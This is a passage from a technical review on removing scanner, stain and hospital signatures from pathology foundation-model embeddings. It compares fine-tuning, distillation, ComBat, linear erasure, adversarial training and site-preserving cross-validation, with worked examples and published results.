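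SPECTRA also improved matching on PLISM. Across scanners, the share of tiles whose true match ranked first among 256 candidates rose from 0.75–0.98, depending on the encoder, to at least 0.99. Across stains, it rose from 0.56–0.83 to 0.88–0.93. These tests used scanner and stain combinations absent from training but the same tissue locations, so they do not measure performance on new tissue.

Both studies have commercial connections. Waiv builds pathology encoders, and the SPECTRA paper's contact address is at Sophont, which developed OpenMidnight. A version of OpenMidnight is one of the seven encoders. Independent tests of the released models are therefore especially useful.

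### Distillation

Distillation trains a small "student" network to imitate a large "teacher". In *Distilling foundation models for robust and efficient models in digital pathology*, Filiot, Dop and colleagues (2025) distilled H-Optimus-0, which has 1.1 billion parameters, into H0-mini, which has 86 million. They created two altered views of each tile and trained the student's output for one view to match the teacher's output for the other. This encourages the student to ignore the alterations. The student cannot succeed by collapsing to the same output for every tile, because the teacher's outputs differ between tissues.

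The team reports that H0-mini is more robust than its teacher, H-Optimus-0, but its advantage on PLISM was clear only when the scanner changed. In that case, H0-mini returned the matching tile among the first ten results for 86% of tiles, compared with 74% for H-Optimus-0. When the stain changed, the figures were 32% and 33%. The two encoders have almost the same average RI in Waiv's tests, at 0.814 and 0.811.

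H0-mini's predictions were more consistent too. The researchers trained simple classifiers on averaged tile embeddings and compared their predictions for the same breast tumors across scanners and stains. For inherited BRCA mutations, the concordance correlation coefficient was 0.92 with H0-mini and 0.42 with H-Optimus-0 in one French cohort, and 0.88 and 0.71 in a US cohort. For estrogen receptor status, both encoders scored 0.97 in one cohort, while H0-mini scored 0.82 and H-Optimus-0 scored 0.72 in another. The AUROC differed little between the encoders for most tasks, so H0-mini's greater consistency did not come with lower accuracy. The authors own stock in Owkin or Bioptimus, the companies whose researchers developed H0-mini.

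Gao and colleagues found in November 2026 that distillation can also reduce robustness. They fine-tuned four foundation models to recognize dividing cells in breast cancer, then distilled them into two small networks, ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt-T. The data contained 4,435 candidate cells from three scanners. The table shows the average F1 on the scanner left out of training, with H-Optimus-0 as the teacher.

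| Training or correction | ResNet-18 | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels, no teacher | 0.711 | 0.736 |
| Distillation | 0.725 | 0.765 |
| Distillation, then one constant added to the scores | 0.762 | 0.801 |
| Distillation, then new normalization statistics and a constant | 0.777 | – |
| Distillation including unlabeled images from the new scanner | 0.788 | 0.805 |
| Teacher itself | 0.814 | 0.814 |

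Distillation raised ResNet-18's AUROC but barely improved its F1, because the cutoff was wrong for the new scanner. The team corrected this by running the teacher on unlabeled images from the new scanner and choosing the constant b that made the student's probabilities agree best with the teacher's. At the best b, the student's average probability equals the teacher's, so the correction transfers the teacher's estimate of how common dividing cells are. Five images were enough to come within 0.005 of the F1 from a cutoff chosen with expert labels. The corrected student uses the teacher's cutoff, so the correction fails when that cutoff is poor, as it was with UNI.

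ResNet-18 also stores the average and spread of its internal signals during training and uses them to scale new images. Recalculating these statistics on the new scanner's images helped further. ConvNeXt-T stores no such statistics, so this step does not apply to it.

Distilling again with the new scanner's unlabeled images gave the best results. Much of the benefit came from the images, since retraining on them without a foundation model gave 0.769 for ResNet-18 and 0.775 for ConvNeXt-T. With Virchow2 as the teacher, the retrained ConvNeXt-T matched its teacher at 0.805. The reason for distilling is speed, and ConvNeXt-T processes cells 62 times as fast as Virchow2 and 98 times as fast as H-Optimus-0.

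The two distillation results can be partly reconciled, because the PLISM test measures which embeddings are close together, while F1 also depends on a fixed cutoff. This can't be the whole explanation, since a constant shift in the predictions would also have lowered H0-mini's concordance on breast tumors. The training data probably matter too, because H0-mini was trained on 43 million tiles from many hospitals, whereas the mitosis students were trained only on cells from two scanners. The mitosis study covers one organ and one task, so it doesn't show that small task-specific networks always lose robustness.

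### Strong augmentation and mixed objectives

Matched scans are scarce, but developers can imitate them by altering ordinary images. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2025) did this in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features* to train low-rank adapters for Phikon and Virchow2. They used a variant called DoRA, which adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately. They trained the adapters with DINO, the student-teacher method on which DINOv2 builds, using views of each image that differed strongly in hue, brightness, contrast, saturation and blur.

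The team used lung cancer slides from TCGA, a Norwegian hospital and a German hospital, and trained a separate adapter on each dataset. They divided the tile embeddings from all three datasets into 200 clusters and measured purity, the average share of a cluster's tiles that came from its most common dataset. Purity fell from 0.99 to 0.57–0.60 for Phikon and from 0.63 to 0.50–0.57 for Virchow2.

Perfect mixing would give a purity of about 0.49, because TCGA supplied 498 of the 1,020 slides and the team took 100 tiles from each slide. The best Virchow2 adapter nearly reached this value. The paper gives the ideal purity as one third, which would be correct only if the datasets were the same size.

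Random embeddings would mix the datasets perfectly, so good mixing alone does not make an encoder useful. Bøe and colleagues looked at tiles from the clusters and judged that the adapters grouped them more by tissue and less by color. They had tested how well the original embeddings predicted survival, but did not report the same test for the adapted ones. The adapters may therefore have removed some useful information, and this loss would not be visible in the clusters.

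Developers can also choose a different objective when they first train an encoder. GenBio AI's *GenBio-PathFM* (2026) uses two objectives, JEPA and DINO, in successive stages. In JEPA, a network learns to predict the embedding of one part of an image from another part. The network doesn't have to reproduce every pixel, but JEPA alone does not discourage a site signature, because one part of a tile helps predict the stain in another.

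GenBio-PathFM had the highest average RI of Waiv's ten encoders before fine-tuning, at 0.886. Its developers also chose training tiles for tissue variety, much as HERO's did, so the mixed objective may not explain the high RI. Fine-tuning still raised its RI to 0.918, which suggests that the original training had not removed all of the center's influence.

### Does invariance remove useful biology?

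Training an encoder to ignore scanner and stain could also make it ignore signs of disease. This is a particular risk with PLISM, because SPECTRA treats neighboring sections from that dataset, each with a different stain, as the same tissue. The sections do not contain exactly the same cells, so SPECTRA may teach the encoder to ignore some real differences.

Average scores show little sign of a large loss. Waiv's fine-tuning raised the mean gene-prediction correlation from 0.398 to 0.411. On 63 whole-slide tasks from Patho-Bench, the mean score rose from 54.9 to 56.6, and all ten encoders improved. Every encoder also became better at recognizing microsatellite instability in colon cancer. These gains are modest. The paper's headline figure, a 43% improvement in performance, is much larger because it is based on the encoders' ranks rather than their scores.

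A model's overall rank can also improve while it gets worse at some tasks. On THUNDER, a benchmark of tile-level tasks, UNI2-h's total rank improved from 26 to 20 (lower is better). It became better calibrated and more robust to images altered to cause errors, but slightly worse at linear classification, learning from a few examples and outlining tissue structures. H0-mini got worse at most THUNDER tasks.

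SPECTRA caused a clearer loss on TCGA-uniform, a dataset of TCGA tiles in 32 classes. Scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 percentage points. According to the SPECTRA study, the encoders may have lost either useful biological information or a shortcut. A shortcut is plausible because the site a TCGA tile came from often reveals the cancer type.

PathoROB's TCGA data, in which the cancer type can't be predicted from the center, give some support to the shortcut explanation. The accuracy of a nearest-neighbor classifier changed there by only −1.5 to +0.9 percentage points. But the classifier chose between two cancer types at a time, which is easier than choosing among 32 classes, so the test could miss a loss of finer detail.

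Performance on some medically important tasks also fell with SPECTRA. The AUROC for grading squamous lung cancer fell for all seven encoders, by 0.045 on average, and the AUROC for EGFR mutations in another type of lung cancer fell for six. All seven encoders were tested on the same patients, so the repeated drop is weaker evidence than seven separate studies would be. The loss may not extend to grading in general, since the score for prostate cancer grading changed by less than one point in either direction with Waiv's method.

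Calibration got worse for four of SPECTRA's seven encoders. For UNI2-h on one small breast dataset, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 8 to 23 percentage points, even though accuracy rose slightly. A laboratory that replaces its encoder with a fine-tuned version should therefore retrain its classifier and recheck the cutoff.

Waiv tested survival prediction, but the SPECTRA team did not. With Waiv's method, average scores over seven survival tasks rose for eight encoders but fell for Phikon and H0-mini. Both studies focused on cancer, so they provide little evidence about conditions such as transplant rejection or inflammatory disease. Waiv tested only encoders trained on images alone, so its method's effect on encoders also trained on text is unknown.

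Neither team trained a probe to predict the center after fine-tuning, so a linear classifier might still use the site signature as a shortcut. Filiot and colleagues acknowledge that RI does not measure how well a model will perform a particular diagnostic task at a new laboratory. With rescanned slides like those from Stockholm, researchers could test robustness directly by comparing how many patients' classifications change between scanners before and after fine-tuning.

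## Correcting embeddings after they are computed

Fine-tuning requires access to an encoder's weights and the computing power to change them. A hospital that has only the embeddings can still correct them, or train its diagnostic model to ignore the site. The simplest correction subtracts each site's average embedding, and the most complex trains a second network to hide the site. Stronger methods can remove more of the site signature, but also more of the information about disease.

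### Subtracting each site's average

Centering subtracts a site's average embedding from each of its embeddings, so all sites end up with the same average. This removes a constant scanner shift if the sites have the same mix of patients. If the mix differs, the averages also differ for biological reasons, and centering removes that difference too.

Suppose one feature of an embedding is 1 for tumor and 0 for normal tissue, and site B's scanner adds 0.5 to it. Tumor appears in 80% of the images from site A and 20% of those from site B. The feature averages 0.8 at site A and 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 at site B.

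| Tissue | Site A | Site B | Site A, centered | Site B, centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumor | 1 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Normal | 0 | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.2 |

Centering widens the gap between tumors at the two sites from 0.5 to 0.6. The new gap equals the difference in tumor share (0.6) times the difference between tumor and normal tissue (1), so it doesn't depend on what the scanner added. Centering would narrow the gap if the scanner added 2, but would create one if the scanner added nothing.

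A regression that includes the class avoids this error:

feature = a + b × tumor + c × site B,

where "tumor" and "site B" are 1 for images in that group and 0 for the rest. For these data, a is 0, b is 1 and c is 0.5, the scanner's true effect. Subtracting 0.5 from every image from site B then lines up the two sites. The hospital needs labels to estimate c, but not to correct the images of later patients. If all the tumors came from one site and all the normal tissue from the other, the data could not separate b from c.

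### ComBat

ComBat began in 2007 as a method for gene-activity data. It extends this regression by letting each site change the spread of a feature as well as its average. For feature v of image j from site i, the model is

y_ijv = α_v + x_ij · β_v + γ_iv + δ_iv ε_ijv.

Here α_v is the overall average, x_ij lists the known characteristics of the patient or tissue, such as age or class, and β_v gives their effects. The site adds the shift γ_iv and multiplies the remaining variation ε_ijv by the scale δ_iv. ComBat estimates all of these, then subtracts the shift and divides the remaining variation by the scale.

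A small site gives noisy estimates, so ComBat pools information across features. It assumes that one site's shifts follow a bell curve over all the features, with mean μ and variance τ², and pulls each estimate toward μ. With n images from the site and features in standard units,

pooled shift = (n τ² × raw shift + δ² × μ) / (n τ² + δ²).

Suppose a feature has a raw shift of 1.0, μ is 0.2, τ² is 0.25 and δ² is 1. With 4 images, the pooled shift is (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6. With 100 images, it is (25 + 0.2)/26 ≈ 0.97, because ComBat gives more weight to the site's own data as the number of images grows.

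Jodoin, Edde and colleagues (2025), in *ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI*, tested when ComBat fails on brain scans that measure how water moves through tissue. They took scans of 441 healthy adults and altered the measurements from some of them to imitate a second site, so they knew what the corrected values should be. With fewer than eight people from the new site, ComBat worked well for those people but badly for others. Results became reasonable with 16 to 32 people. The correction was also wrong when age affected the measurements differently at the two sites, because ComBat fits a single age effect for both.

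Disease caused the same problem in an Alzheimer's study as in the centering example. One site had 100 healthy people and 52 with Alzheimer's disease or milder cognitive impairment. When the site's shift and scale were estimated from everyone, ComBat moved the patients into the healthy range. When they were estimated from only the healthy people and the correction was then applied to everyone, the patients stayed distinct. A pathology laboratory could do the same by estimating the correction from normal tissue, which in the centering example differs between the sites by 0.5, the scanner's true effect.

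ComBat has had mixed results on pathology embeddings. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, applied it to embeddings from six encoders in four two-class tasks, each with slides from two centers. They trained slide classifiers on data with five strengths of association between center and class, and tested them on data with no association. The six encoders, four tasks and two ways of combining tiles into a slide prediction gave 48 comparisons of balanced accuracy, averaged over the range of association strengths. ComBat lowered this average in 34 comparisons and raised it in 14, with a mean change of −0.63 percentage points.

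| Dataset | Comparisons that improved | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CAMELYON16 (lymph node) | 9 of 12 | +1.6 |
| TCGA (lung) | 2 of 12 | −0.9 |
| AI4SKIN (skin) | 2 of 12 | −0.9 |
| TCGA (breast) | 1 of 12 | −2.3 |

The largest losses were 4.0 to 8.5 points, for CONCH and KEEP on the breast slides, where the other four encoders lost at most about 2 points. CONCH and KEEP had the weakest center signatures in the study, so ComBat had little to remove and could mostly do harm. The paper does not say whether the ComBat model included the class. If it did not, damage would be expected, as in the centering example, because center and class were linked in most of the training sets. But this can't fully explain the losses, since the CAMELYON16 results mostly improved.

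### Linear erasure

Linear erasure removes the directions in an embedding that let a linear classifier predict the site. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced an iterative version. It trains a linear classifier to predict an attribute, here the site, then projects the embeddings so that they no longer vary in the direction the classifier used. One projection is usually not enough, because other directions can carry part of the same information. The method therefore repeats both steps on the projected embeddings until a new classifier does no better than chance.

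Choosing the direction more carefully can make most of these rounds unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removed gender from word embeddings by projecting out the difference between the two groups' average embeddings. This single projection removed gender about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method, and it changed the nearest neighbors of fewer words.

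*LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for the smallest change that does the job:

r(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(+1/2) (x − μ).

Here μ is the average embedding and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. The calculation has four steps:

1. Subtract μ and multiply by Σ^(+1/2), an inverse square root of Σ. This rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction.
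2. Apply the projection P, which keeps only the directions in which the rescaled embeddings are correlated with the site.
3. Multiply by Σ^(1/2) to undo the rescaling.
4. Subtract the result from the original embedding.

A set of k sites differs in at most k − 1 such directions, so erasing the signatures of 34 centers from Virchow's 1,280-number embeddings would remove at most 33 directions.

LEACE guarantees *linear guardedness*, meaning that no linear classifier can predict the site from the erased embeddings with a lower average loss than one that ignores the image and always gives the same probabilities. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), LEACE achieves this with the smallest average squared change of any affine method (one that multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant). The guarantee applies only to the data used for the calculation, so it does not cover a new hospital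 whose scanner shifts the embeddings in another direction.

*LEACE* also derives a version for when the site of every image is known. This version subtracts the part of each embedding that a linear regression on the site label explains, which is the same as subtracting each site's mean and adding back the overall mean. Centering each site therefore already provides linear guardedness, and the main advantage of ordinary LEACE is that it doesn't need site labels for later images.

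Linear erasure can therefore have the same flaw as centering. In the worked example, both sites have an average of 0 after centering, as linear guardedness requires. But among tumors, the feature is 0.2 at site A and 0.8 at site B, so a classifier limited to tumors could identify the site every time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes this global condition from a within-class one, which requires the sites to match among tumors and, separately, among normal tissue. When one site has 80% tumors and the other 20%, an embedding whose average differs between tumor and normal tissue can meet one of these conditions but not both. SPLINCE, a variant of linear erasure, protects the disease signal by preserving the covariance between the embedding and the diagnosis, but it does not resolve this conflict.

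The guarantee also doesn't cover AUROC, which depends on ranking. Suppose a feature is always 0 at site A, while at site B it is −1 for three quarters of the images and 3 for the rest. The feature averages 0 at both sites, but a random image from site A has a higher value than a random image from site B 75% of the time, so the AUROC for predicting site from this feature is 0.75.

Nonlinear classifiers can find site information that linear ones miss. Suppose two features rise and fall together at one hospital but move in opposite directions at another. If each feature has the same average and spread at both hospitals, centering, ComBat and LEACE leave the data unchanged, yet a classifier that multiplies the two features can tell the hospitals apart. In brain MRI, Tao and colleagues found that ComBat lowered the accuracy of site prediction but left some site information in the embeddings. CovBat,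 a later variant of ComBat, also adjusts how features vary together.

Removing only part of the signature can still help. Sharma and Tapadiva used a simple form of linear erasure to remove three scanner directions from blood-cell embeddings, and cell classification on new datasets improved.

### Orthogonalizing chest X-ray embeddings

Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues (2023), in *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings*, used a related correction to remove age, sex and race from chest X-ray embeddings. The corrected embeddings are

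E′ = (I − QQᵀ) E.

E has one row per X-ray, and the columns of Q span every combination of the recorded attributes. In effect, the method uses linear regression to predict each feature from the attributes and keeps only the residual.

On MIMIC-CXR, the AUROC for predicting sex from CXR Foundation embeddings fell from 0.979 to 0.507. Diagnosis worsened only slightly, with the average AUROC across findings falling from 0.789 to about 0.778 and the AUROC for fluid around the lungs falling from 0.870 to 0.859. On CheXpert, the average diagnostic AUROC rose slightly with CheSS, an encoder trained on Korean X-rays. The team tested only linear models, so a nonlinear classifier might still have recovered the attributes.

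The same calculation would work with the hospital or the type of X-ray machine in place of sex, but Weber and colleagues did not test either. Correcting for machine type could harm diagnosis more, since a finding that is more common on portable images would lose part of its signal.

The method is also awkward to use in a clinic. The team computed Q for the test images from the test patients' own attributes, so the correction requires those attributes and a batch of patients. For one patient, the formula would return only zeros, because each embedding value is an exact multiple of that patient's age. Applying the regression fitted to the training data would avoid this.

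### Adversarial training

Other methods erase an attribute by training two components against each other. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes one such method, RLACE, which trains a linear classifier to recover the attribute and a projection of limited size to prevent that recovery. Adversarial training replaces the projection with a small neural network and can use a nonlinear classifier, so it can also target traces that linear erasure leaves behind.

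The small network transforms the frozen embedding and passes the result to two classifiers, one for the diagnosis and one for the site. The site classifier learns to identify the site as well as it can. The small network learns to minimize

diagnosis loss − λ × site loss,

so it improves when the diagnosis becomes easier to predict and the site becomes harder. The weight λ sets the balance. In practice, software reverses the sign of the training signal that comes back from the site classifier, a technique called gradient reversal.

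If disease and site are linked, adversarial training penalizes the network for preserving diagnostic information. In the centering example, with equal numbers of images from each site, 80% of the tumors come from site A and 80% of the normal tissue comes from site B. A classifier could therefore identify the site with 80% accuracy from the diagnosis alone. The small network can reduce that accuracy to 50% only by blurring the difference between tumor and normal tissue. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* warns of this problem and compares sites within each class instead. It also points out that adversarial methods need several labeled training sites, because a single site provides no site differences to remove.

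That study proposes SICA, a non-adversarial method that combines the within-class comparison with training a network to give similar outputs for two recolored versions of an image. With frozen embeddings from a pathology foundation model, SICA raised the AUROC for oral cancer from 0.923 to 0.934 on five simulated centers, which differed only in stain. But every method in the study fell to chance on 150 patients from other institutions. Their images had a different magnification, which methods that target stain can't correct for.

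A site classifier that fails at the end of adversarial training is weak evidence that the signature is gone, because the classifier may have been too small or poorly trained. A better test is to train a new, nonlinear classifier on the finished embeddings. In the 20-encoder study of June 2026, Kömen and colleagues found that correcting embeddings after they were computed reduced but did not eliminate the risk of errors caused by the hospital signature.

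### Masking features with a sparse autoencoder

Erasure would do less damage if some features carried only the scanner and others only the disease. Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, tried to create such features with a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that rewrites an embedding as a longer list of numbers, most of them close to zero, from which it can reconstruct the original. Its training loss is

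‖reconstruction − original‖² + λ × (sum of the new features),

and the second term pushes the new features toward zero. The team expanded H0-mini's 768 numbers into 3,840.

They used small spots of prostate cancer tissue from patients in Hamburg, with 8,141 matched images from each of two acquisition conditions. They trained a linear classifier on the new features to tell the two conditions apart. They then set the features with the largest positive weights to zero and trained a second linear classifier, on one condition only, to predict whether the cancer would return within five years. The table shows the AUROC for predicting relapse.

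| Test images | Original embedding | All 3,840 features | 256 masked | 3,500 masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two known conditions | 0.684 | 0.693 | 0.696 | 0.692 |
| Four new conditions | 0.614 | 0.609 | 0.610 | 0.622 |

The gains are small, and much of the improvement on the known conditions came from the autoencoder rather than the masking. The best number of features to mask also depends on where the classifier will be used. A developer with images only from the known conditions would mask 256 features, which did slightly worse than the original embedding on the new conditions. Masking 3,500 features did better on the new conditions, except on thin sections, where the AUROC fell from 0.605 to 0.586.

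Masking 3,500 features leaves only 340, so the classifier is also less able to fit chance patterns in its training data. The team masked random features for comparison when measuring a robustness index, but not when predicting relapse, so the gain on new conditions may come partly from having fewer features.

### What a new hospital has to supply

ComBat has to estimate a shift and scale for each site. In the original version, adding a site also changes the average that all the others are aligned to, so earlier corrections no longer apply. Jodoin and colleagues avoid this by aligning each site separately to one fixed reference dataset. A hospital can then estimate its correction once and apply it to later patients, as long as its equipment and procedures stay the same.

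Some methods need no labels from the new hospital. *Input- and Feature-Space Correction for Cross-Hospital IHC Grading* (2026) predicts grades for tissue stained with antibodies to show a particular protein. With UNI embeddings and no correction, macro-F1 at the other institution ranged from 0.356 to 0.817 across three proteins and both directions of transfer. Some of its corrections adjust the training embeddings to match statistics from unlabeled tiles at the new hospital. These tiles are easy to collect, but without labels the method can't separate the effect of the hospital's stain on its average embedding from the effect of seeing more high-grade tumors.

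Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, tried to estimate the correction from a single slide. Simply subtracting the slide's average would fail, because a slide that is mostly tumor has an unusual average for biological reasons. Their method, SLIDERULER, instead compares tissue with similar tissue:

1. It takes nine other regions from the same slide as controls.
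2. It matches each control to similar regions from a reference scanner, ignoring the directions that scanners affect most.
3. It takes the median difference between the controls and their matches as a summary of the scanner's effect.
4. It uses a linear map, learned from slides scanned on several machines, to convert this summary into a correction for the region of interest.

They tested it on SCORPION with two small pathology encoders, Prost40M and a version of DistillPath, using a Leica scanner as the reference. The table shows the average distance between a region's embedding and the embedding of the same region on the reference scanner. A scanner labeled "new" supplied no training images.

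| Correction | Prost40M, known | Prost40M, new | DistillPath, known | DistillPath, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7 | 18.7 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| Average scanner shift | 11.3 | 15.9 | 13.8 | 15.8 |
| One linear map for all slides | 9.6 | 13.3 | 14.4 | 15.4 |
| SLIDERULER | 11.5 | 13.9 | 13.8 | 14.7 |

SLIDERULER reduced the distances by 16.3% to 38.5%, but simpler corrections often did as well or better. For a known scanner, subtracting the average shift was about as effective. Hou and Huang replaced the controls with regions from other slides on the same scanner to measure how much the slide contributed. The improvement shrank by only 6.3% to 8.9%, so most of the correction is common to all slides from a scanner. FEATMAP, which the University of Chicago offers for harmonizing embeddings without retraining the encoder, also learns its correction from paired scans.

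With Prost40M on new scanners, SLIDERULER made 3.1% of the regions noticeably worse, compared with 19.6% for the single linear map, a difference that the average distance does not show. SLIDERULER may therefore be the safer choice for an unfamiliar scanner, although neither result shows the effect on diagnosis.

A single slide may also contain too little suitable tissue. For prostate biopsies, the researchers proposed using only benign glands and connective tissue as controls, with at least 16 areas of each. When they sampled 512 areas per scan, 29 of 105 scans met this requirement. Sampling 2,048 areas raised this to 58. Scans that fell short almost always had too few areas of benign glands. Too few patients had enough tissue on matched scans, so the researchers could not test whether such controls improve grading.

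### Constraining the diagnostic model

Developers can also leave the site signature in the embedding and teach the diagnostic model not to use it, by training the model to make the same prediction for every scan of the same tissue. This addresses the error directly and preserves information that another task may need.

Carloni and colleagues did this with a loss called ScanGen. A small network h transforms the frozen embeddings before the model combines them into a prediction for the slide. For two specimens m and n and two scanners 1 and 2, the loss is

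(1 − α) × d(m₁, m₂)² + α × max(0, r − d(m₁, n₁))²,

where d is the cosine distance after h. The first term pulls together two scans of one specimen. The second pushes apart different specimens from the same scanner if they are closer than r, which prevents h from making everything identical. Developers add this loss to the ordinary loss for the diagnosis. The scanner pairs need no diagnostic labels, and the team used only 54 specimens for this part of the training.

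The table shows the effect on predicting EGFR mutations in lung cancer, using the coefficient of variation between scanners.

| Encoder | Variation across scanners | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.389 → 0.121 | 0.738 → 0.768 |
| Virchow | 0.443 → 0.206 | 0.744 → 0.758 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.324 → 0.215 | 0.821 → 0.835 |
| UNI | 0.401 → 0.318 | 0.733 → 0.744 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.450 → 0.414 | 0.736 → 0.770 |

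The coefficient of variation fell for every encoder, though by only 8% for Prov-GigaPath. It also falls if training moves all the scores farther from zero, so part of the decrease may not reflect better agreement. The 54 specimens came from the same collection as the test cohort, which may explain part of the AUROC gains.

The scanners in these results had all supplied training pairs. In a harder test, Carloni and colleagues trained with only some of the six scanners and tested on all six. Training with three scanners reduced the variation by 27%, and the benefit leveled off at five. Two Leica Aperio models were the least useful pair, so a few dissimilar scanners are more useful for training than several similar ones.

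Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models for computational pathology*, tested the idea on a much larger scale, with eight encoders and 27,042 slide images from 6,155 patients with colorectal cancer. They added two robustness losses. An embedding loss based on InfoNCE pulls together embeddings of matching areas from different scanners and pushes apart embeddings of areas from different patients. A score loss penalizes the squared difference between the final predictions for two scans of the same slide.

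The main test used 2,875 patients from a clinical trial, with two tissue sections from each. A British laboratory prepared and scanned one section, and a Norwegian laboratory stained the other and scanned it on five machines. The models sorted patients into two groups by predicted outcome. With ordinary training, they put two images of the same patient in the same group 75% of the time with Hibou-L, 82% with Phikon-v2 and 85% to 91% with the other six encoders. With the robustness losses, agreement exceeded 93% for those six and also improved for Hibou-L and Phikon-v2. Ten of the 15 possible pairs of images per patient differ only in the scanner, so these averages mostly reflect scanner changes rather than differences in slide preparation.

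Accuracy did not fall. The models ranked patients by outcome more accurately with every encoder except Virchow2. In a second task, predicting whether an early tumor had spread to the lymph nodes, accuracy improved with all eight encoders. With Virchow2, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.73 and agreement between images from 80% to 97%. A likely reason is that models that can no longer rely on the scanner have to make better use of the tissue.

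The score loss alone produced most of the gain in consistency, and adding the embedding loss made the gains in accuracy more reliable. The score loss is practical because it needs only two scans of each slide and a comparison of the model's outputs. However, a model could minimize it by giving every patient the same score, and putting very high weights on the losses did reduce accuracy. The best weight ranged from 7.5 to 150, depending on the encoder and the task, so a developer needs a separate set of rescanned slides to choose it for each new diagnostic model.

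## Telling technical effects from real population differences

A site signature can reflect the patients' ancestry, age, disease stage and reason for referral, as well as the stain and scanner. Hospitals also differ in how doctors label what they see. The review *Site effects how-to and when* notes that "site" and "cohort" are often impossible to tell apart. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, the mass was malignant in 36 of 78 test cases at Duke, 27 of 103 at Emory and 447 of 449 in a third dataset, and the patients' ages differed too. A developer would want to remove the effect of a scanner, but might need to keep information showing that one hospital's tumors are more advanced.

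### When one hospital supplies every tumor

Suppose one feature of an embedding averages a in normal tissue from hospital B. Tumor raises it by b, and coming from hospital A raises it by s, for whatever reason. If these effects simply add up, the four averages are:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Tumor | a + b + s | a + b |
| Normal | a + s | a |

If A supplies only tumors and B only normal tissue, the data contain just the top-left and bottom-right cells. The difference between them is b + s. If it equals 1.5, tumor could account for 1 and the hospital for 0.5, or the hospital could account for all of it. With a million more images of the same two kinds, we could estimate the sum more precisely but still couldn't tell how much of it comes from each. Kömen and colleagues used a training set in which hospital and label were completely linked, and neither ComBat nor any other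 statistical correction can separate the two effects in it.

A few patients in the empty cells make b and s estimable. Suppose each hospital supplies 500 patients, with one image each, and m of them belong to the hospital's rarer class. Within each cell, the feature has a standard deviation of 1. The best estimate of b is the average of the tumor–normal differences within the two hospitals, and its standard error is

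√{[1/(500 − m) + 1/m] / 2}.

With 5 rare patients per hospital, b and s each have a 95% margin of error of ±0.62. The margin falls to ±0.21 with 50 rare patients and ±0.12 with 250, which is full balance. The sum b + s has a margin of ±0.12 even with 5 rare patients, so a dataset can give a precise estimate of the sum when its estimates of b and s are imprecise. Extra tiles from the same few patients help little because they share those patients' individual characteristics.

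The calculation assumes that the hospital shifts tumor and normal tissue equally. A strong nuclear stain could violate this assumption because it would change a tumor packed with nuclei more than connective tissue. Comparing the tumor effect at the two hospitals tests the assumption, but with 5 rare patients at each, the comparison has a margin of about ±1.25.

Including samples from every combination of disease status and hospital makes it possible to separate the effect of disease from the effect of hospital, but the estimated hospital effect still combines differences in technique with differences in patients. If one hospital's patients are older and age changes the tissue, the hospital effect includes the effect of age.

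### Keeping each TCGA site in one fold

Howard and colleagues examined both technical effects and population differences between sites in six TCGA cancers. In breast cancer, ancestry, age, receptor status and several other characteristics varied significantly between sites, and tumor stage varied between sites in all six cancers. Most patients' disease progressed within three years at only two of the breast cancer sites.

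Differences between sites in patients' recorded clinical characteristics account for little of the site signature. A network trained on images identified the site with an average AUROC of 0.964 to 0.998, depending on the cancer, while one trained on those characteristics averaged 0.623.

The team also ran a simulation with breast cancer slides from a single site, the University of Pittsburgh. A network had to pick out 23 target slides from 69. The team varied how many of the targets lacked estrogen receptors, a biological difference, and how many had an artificial stain change. When all the targets had the stain change, the AUROC was 1.00, and it stayed at 0.934 or higher after stain normalization. These values resemble those for real sites. Howard and colleagues conclude that batch effects are the main reason sites are so easy to identify. The simulation shows that stain alone could produce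 such accuracy, but it can't rule out a contribution from unrecorded biology, and its result depends on how strong a stain change the team chose.

Ordinary cross-validation divides the data into folds and spreads each hospital's patients across all of them, so a shortcut learned in training also works in testing. Howard and colleagues proposed preserved-site cross-validation, which keeps all of a hospital's patients in a single fold. They used quadratic programming, an optimization method, to assign hospitals to three folds so that the label's frequency was as equal as possible across them. The frequencies were perfectly balanced for 32 of 58 labels and clearly uneven for 7, all of them in colorectal cancer.

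The AUROC fell by an average of 0.069 across the 58 labels, with changes ranging from a gain of 0.042 to a loss of 0.291. Of the 56 labels that networks could predict under ordinary cross-validation, 51 had a lower AUROC and 20 were no longer detectable. The table shows some of the largest losses.

| Label | Cancer | Ordinary | Preserved-site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
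| Genetic ancestry | Squamous lung | 0.789 | 0.504 |
| Genetic ancestry | Colorectal | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| ALK gene fusion | Squamous lung | 0.678 | 0.404 |
| Progression within 3 years | Squamous lung | 0.589 | 0.485 |

Accuracy fell much less for labels with a clear basis in the tissue, including tumor grade, estrogen receptor status and the distinction between lobular and ductal breast cancer. This contrast is good evidence that the lost accuracy had come largely from recognizing sites. Unfamiliar stains may explain some of the loss, and results for rare alterations such as ALK fusions vary a lot by chance.

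The University of Chicago was the only breast cancer site where most patients had African ancestry. Networks trained with ordinary cross-validation wrongly assigned African ancestry to tiles from its patients of European ancestry more often than networks trained with the preserved-site method did. This would be expected if ordinary cross-validation let networks use site signatures to predict ancestry. Only three of the site's 20 patients had European ancestry, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

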